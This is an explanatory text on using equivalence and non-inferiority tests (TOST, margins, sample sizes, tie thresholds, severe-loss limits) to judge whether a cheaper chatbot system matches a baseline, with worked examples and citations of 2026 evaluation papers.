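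Non-inferiority is the natural standard for a cheaper replacement, because nobody would object if the replacement turned out to be much better. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes the test for a candidate model that has some other advantage, such as lower cost. Equivalence fits a claim that quality hasn't changed much in either direction. The team could write "no worse than before, within our margin" if it tests for non-inferiority, and keep "of comparable quality" for equivalence.

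In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues (2026) show why the distinction matters. At Microsoft, they had models turn 635 written business rules into workflows, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether each was valid. They tested whether a cheaper model with a better pipeline could match stronger models that used a single long prompt, with a margin of 5 points set beforehand.

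The cheaper model's pass rate was 0.8 points above GPT-5.2's, and the 90% interval (-2.0 to +3.6) fell within the equivalence margin, so the two were equivalent. Its pass rate was 3.5 points below Opus 4.6's. That difference was not significant either (p = 0.067), but its interval (-6.4 to -0.5) extended beyond the margin, so Iyer and colleagues called the result near-parity instead of a match.

### Testing the 200 pairs

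The standard equivalence test is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. For the half-win rate it works as follows:

1. Choose the margin. Here it is 10 points, so the acceptable range is 40% to 60%.
2. Calculate the half-win rate and its standard error.
3. Calculate the 90% interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the half-win rate.
4. Declare equivalence only if the whole interval is inside the acceptable range.

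| | k = 0 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-win rate | 57.5% | 45.0% |
| Standard error | 3.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 90% interval | 52.2% to 62.8% | 41.4% to 48.6% |
| p-value against a true rate of 40% or less | below 0.001 | 0.012 |
| p-value against a true rate of 60% or more | 0.22 | below 0.001 |
| Equivalent within 10 points? | No | Yes |

The p-values come from two one-sided tests, each at the 5% significance level. To declare equivalence, one test must rule out a rate at or below the lower limit, and the other must rule out a rate at or above the upper limit. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the limits gives the same answer, because the interval leaves 5% outside at each end. The true rate can't be beyond both limits at once, so the overall chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%.

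At k = 0, equivalence can't be established because the new system might be more than 10 points above parity. The new system is still non-inferior, and it is also superior.

At k = 1, the new system passes the equivalence test but is also significantly worse than the baseline, since the 95% interval for its win rate runs from 40.7% to 49.3%. These results are compatible because the significance test provides evidence of a difference, while the equivalence test limits its size. A true rate of 45% would be both below 50% and within 10 points of it. The team should report both results, for example as "slightly worse, but within the 10 points we had agreed to accept".

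*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports a similar result for two systems that adjust the sound of audio on request. The 90% interval for the difference in listeners' ratings ran from +0.002 to +0.229 on a five-point scale. The interval was entirely above zero, but the systems counted as equivalent because it was inside the margin of 0.25. They would not have counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.2.

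A margin of 10 points is generous because it allows a half-win rate as low as 40%, which means 20 more losses than wins in every 100 comparisons. A margin of 5 points allows only 10 more losses than wins, and with that margin the team's data fail the equivalence test at k = 0, 1 and 2.

The test also assumes that the autorater's verdicts are correct. Random errors pull the win rate towards 50%, which makes equivalence easier to declare. The team should therefore use a win rate corrected with human ratings, along with its larger standard error. In the earlier example with 150 human-rated pairs, the combined estimate was 49.5% with a standard error of 3.2 points. The 90% interval is 44.2% to 54.8%, which is inside a 10-point margin but not a 5-point one.

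### How many comparisons are enough

If two systems are truly equal, the number of comparisons needed for an 80% chance of passing the test is:

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × (1 − tie rate) / (4 × margin²)

The 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level. The 1.28 leaves a 10% chance of crossing each limit by bad luck, or 20% in total. For a margin of 5 points, the formula simplifies to about 857 × (1 − tie rate), so the team would need 728 comparisons with 15% ties, or 343 with 60% ties. Halving the margin quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

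The team needs the fewest comparisons when the two systems are truly equal. If the new system's true win rate is 48%, it is only 3 points above the lower limit of 45%, and the team needs about 1,460 comparisons if 15% are ties, twice as many as for equal systems.

Correcting for the autorater's errors requires even more data. An 80% chance of passing with a 5-point margin requires a standard error of about 1.7 points, roughly half the 3.2 points in the earlier example. Reducing it that far would take more than 500 human ratings, up from 150, and over 3,000 autorater verdicts on other pairs, up from 1,000. A team that can't collect this much data should say that it can only test a wider margin.

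Published sample sizes can be too small. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) calculates how many test questions it takes to show that a compressed model is as accurate as the original. The formula has the same structure, with the share of questions that only one model gets right in place of (1 − tie rate). But it uses 0.84 instead of 1.28, which gives a 60% chance of passing when the models are equally accurate, not the 80% that Singh reports. In one example with a 2-point margin, Singh's formula gives 2,730 questions, while using 1.28 gives about 3,780. The experiment used 1,000, which is too few by either calculation.

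Another option is to test in batches and stop when the answer is clear. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) compared this with a fixed sample of 1,200 examples on about 1,000 pairs of models. The fixed sample separated 55% of the pairs with 95% confidence, and the batch method separated 76%. With an equivalence margin of 2 points, the batch method could also stop early when two models were clearly within the margin. Stopping early requires a statistical method designed for repeated checks. If a team recalculates an ordinary confidence interval after every batch and stops when it likes the result, the chance of error is higher than the interval's confidence level implies.

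### Fixing the threshold and the margin together

The sample-size formula makes a wide tie threshold look attractive, because more ties mean fewer comparisons. But a high tie rate also makes the same margin more permissive. This table shows the worst result that a 5-point margin allows, a half-win rate of 45%, at different tie rates:

| Ties | Wins | Losses | Share of decided comparisons lost |
|---|---|---|---|
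| 15% | 37.5% | 47.5% | 56% |
| 60% | 15% | 25% | 63% |
| 80% | 5% | 15% | 75% |
| 90% | 0% | 10% | 100% |

With 90% ties, the new system could lose every comparison that had a winner and still be exactly on the limit.

An insensitive autorater can cause the same problem. In the example where people preferred the old system four times as often, 25 pairs were too few to pass an equivalence test with a 10-point margin. With 200 pairs and the same proportions, the 90% interval is 41.5% to 46.5%, which passes.

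A coarse measure can miss a difference that a finer one detects. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether language models can tell when someone has altered their internal computations. One model gave the same yes-or-no answer in every usable trial, so its answers were identical in altered and normal runs. Its stated confidence did differ, with a score of 64.7% on a measure that counts ties as half and puts chance at 50%.

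The team therefore has to choose the threshold and the margin together, before it sees the results. For example, it could count only differences most users would notice (k = 1) and accept at most 4 more losses than wins per 100 comparisons, a margin of 2 points. With 60% ties, this would take about 2,140 comparisons. The team should also compare the autorater's tie rate with the human tie rate on the same pairs. If people pick a winner in many of the autorater's ties, passing the test is weak evidence that the systems are comparable.

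### Margins in recent papers

Many developers still claim equivalence without stating a margin. Singh audited 16 equivalence claims about compressed models in research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation, and none stated a margin in advance. The claims may be true, but readers can't check them against a standard the developers set.

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote answers in a different style, and needed to show that quality hadn't changed before attributing differences in scores to the autoraters. People compared 250 pairs for each kind of rewriting on a five-point scale, where 3 meant equivalent. The margin, set in advance, was 0.30 either side of 3, and all the average ratings fell within it. The lowest was 2.94, for the overall quality of answers that were made longer or shorter.

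The margin of 0.30 was wider than necessary. An average of 2.70 could mean that people rated 30% of the answers one step worse and none better, which is not a negligible difference. But based on the reported spread of ratings, even the lowest average would have passed with a much tighter margin of about 0.12.

In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) also set a margin beforehand, of 10 percentage points, when comparing models' accuracy on the same kinds of puzzle in English and Korean. English accuracy minus Korean accuracy ranged from -2.7 to +5.0 points. The model with the largest difference scored 49.5% in English and 44.5% in Korean, so it solved about a tenth fewer puzzles in Korean. Whether its performance in the two languages counts as equivalent depends on what the model is for.

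Margins are less convincing when they are chosen after the results are known. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) label an equivalence analysis as exploratory because a reviewer suggested its 7-point margin after they had seen the outcomes.

Ferrara avoided choosing a margin and reported the smallest one that the data support:

smallest margin = distance from 50% + 1.645 × standard error

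Across more than 11,000 paired trials, the effect was less than 0.15 percentage points. Ferrara points out that with so many trials, even a trivial effect would be statistically significant, so a limit on its size is more useful than a significance test.

On the chatbot team's data, the smallest margin is 12.8 points at k = 0, 8.6 at k = 1 and 5.9 at k = 2. Readers can compare these figures with the margin they would accept, but the team still has to decide whether 8.6 points is acceptable. The figures also fall as k rises, even though the answers are the same.

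Even the right statistical test can mislead if the scores are unreliable. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) used equivalence tests to compare multiple-choice questions written by each of two models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5-nano, with questions from the SAT, a US university entrance exam. The same two models also graded all the questions. If they favour their own work, weaker questions could pass as equivalent.

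### How to justify a margin

The best way to choose a margin is to start with its effect on users. If the chatbot answers 10,000 questions a day, a margin of 5 points allows 1,000 more worse answers than better ones every day. The team can ask whoever is responsible for the product whether the savings justify that. The acceptable margin will probably differ between questions about opening hours and questions about medicine doses, so one margin may not suit every kind of question.

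A known improvement can also provide a reference point for the margin. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used a margin of 3 points, which is below the smallest gain from moving to a larger model (5.2 points). It also checked that its main verdicts stayed the same for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points. By contrast, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) used a margin of 5 points, the same size as the effect it was trying to rule out, and had only three runs per condition. It acknowledges that its result is compatible with an effect of that size.

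Some margins depend on the precision of the experiment. Brom and Li chose 2 points because it was about the smallest difference they could reliably detect with 2,000 items, and they advise users for whom errors are serious to choose a smaller margin. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) set its margin to a share of a known effect or twice the standard error, whichever was larger. The share of the known effect was larger in every case there, but in a noisier experiment twice the standard error would be larger, and the rule would have the drawback of widening the margin when the evidence was weaker.

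As another reference point, the chatbot team could generate two sets of answers from the old system and have the autorater compare them. This shows how many ties and severe losses occur when nothing has changed. If 3 of 200 answers are "much worse" on a second run of the old system, then 24 from the new system are a real deterioration. The comparison can't set the margin directly, because the expected half-win rate is 50% however much the answers vary.

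Same-system tests can also reveal whether an autorater reports differences where none exist. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), the judges rated all 96 pairs of functionally equivalent answers as ties in each set of tests. Those pairs came from fixed templates, so real chatbot answers would be a harder test.

Human disagreement limits how small a useful margin can be. If one panel of people gives the new system 52% and an equally good panel gives it 47%, a 2-point margin is too small to check against either panel. The margin Omar and colleagues use for autoraters also grows with human disagreement. But disagreement between raters doesn't make bad answers less harmful, so inconsistent ratings alone don't justify a wider margin.

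### Severe losses behind an average

Two systems can be equivalent on average and still give very different answers, so switching from one to the other can make answers worse for some users. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 maths questions, averaging over five runs. Their accuracy differed by only 0.58 points, but 9.1% of the answers were right only with one version and 8.5% only with the other. In 128 of 145 published comparisons where a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, the two models did not get all the same questions right.

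The size of the losses matters too. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the rewritten answers whose ratings averaged 2.94 passed the equivalence test easily, but 6.3% of the individual ratings were "worse" or "much worse". Some of those ratings may be noise, but if a claim depends on no answer having become worse, somebody should read the answers that received them.

In the chatbot team's data, 24 answers were rated "much worse", a severe-loss rate of 12% (95% interval roughly 8% to 17%). The new system still passes the 10-point equivalence test at k = 1.

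The team should therefore set a separate limit for severe losses and test it in the same way. With a limit of 5%, the new system would clearly fail. Showing that severe losses are rare takes a large sample. Even if none of the 200 answers had been much worse, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, and ruling out a rate of 1% would take about 300 pairs with no severe losses. For the most dangerous errors, such as a wrong medicine dose, the team would do better to write questions designed to provoke them than to rely on a random sample.
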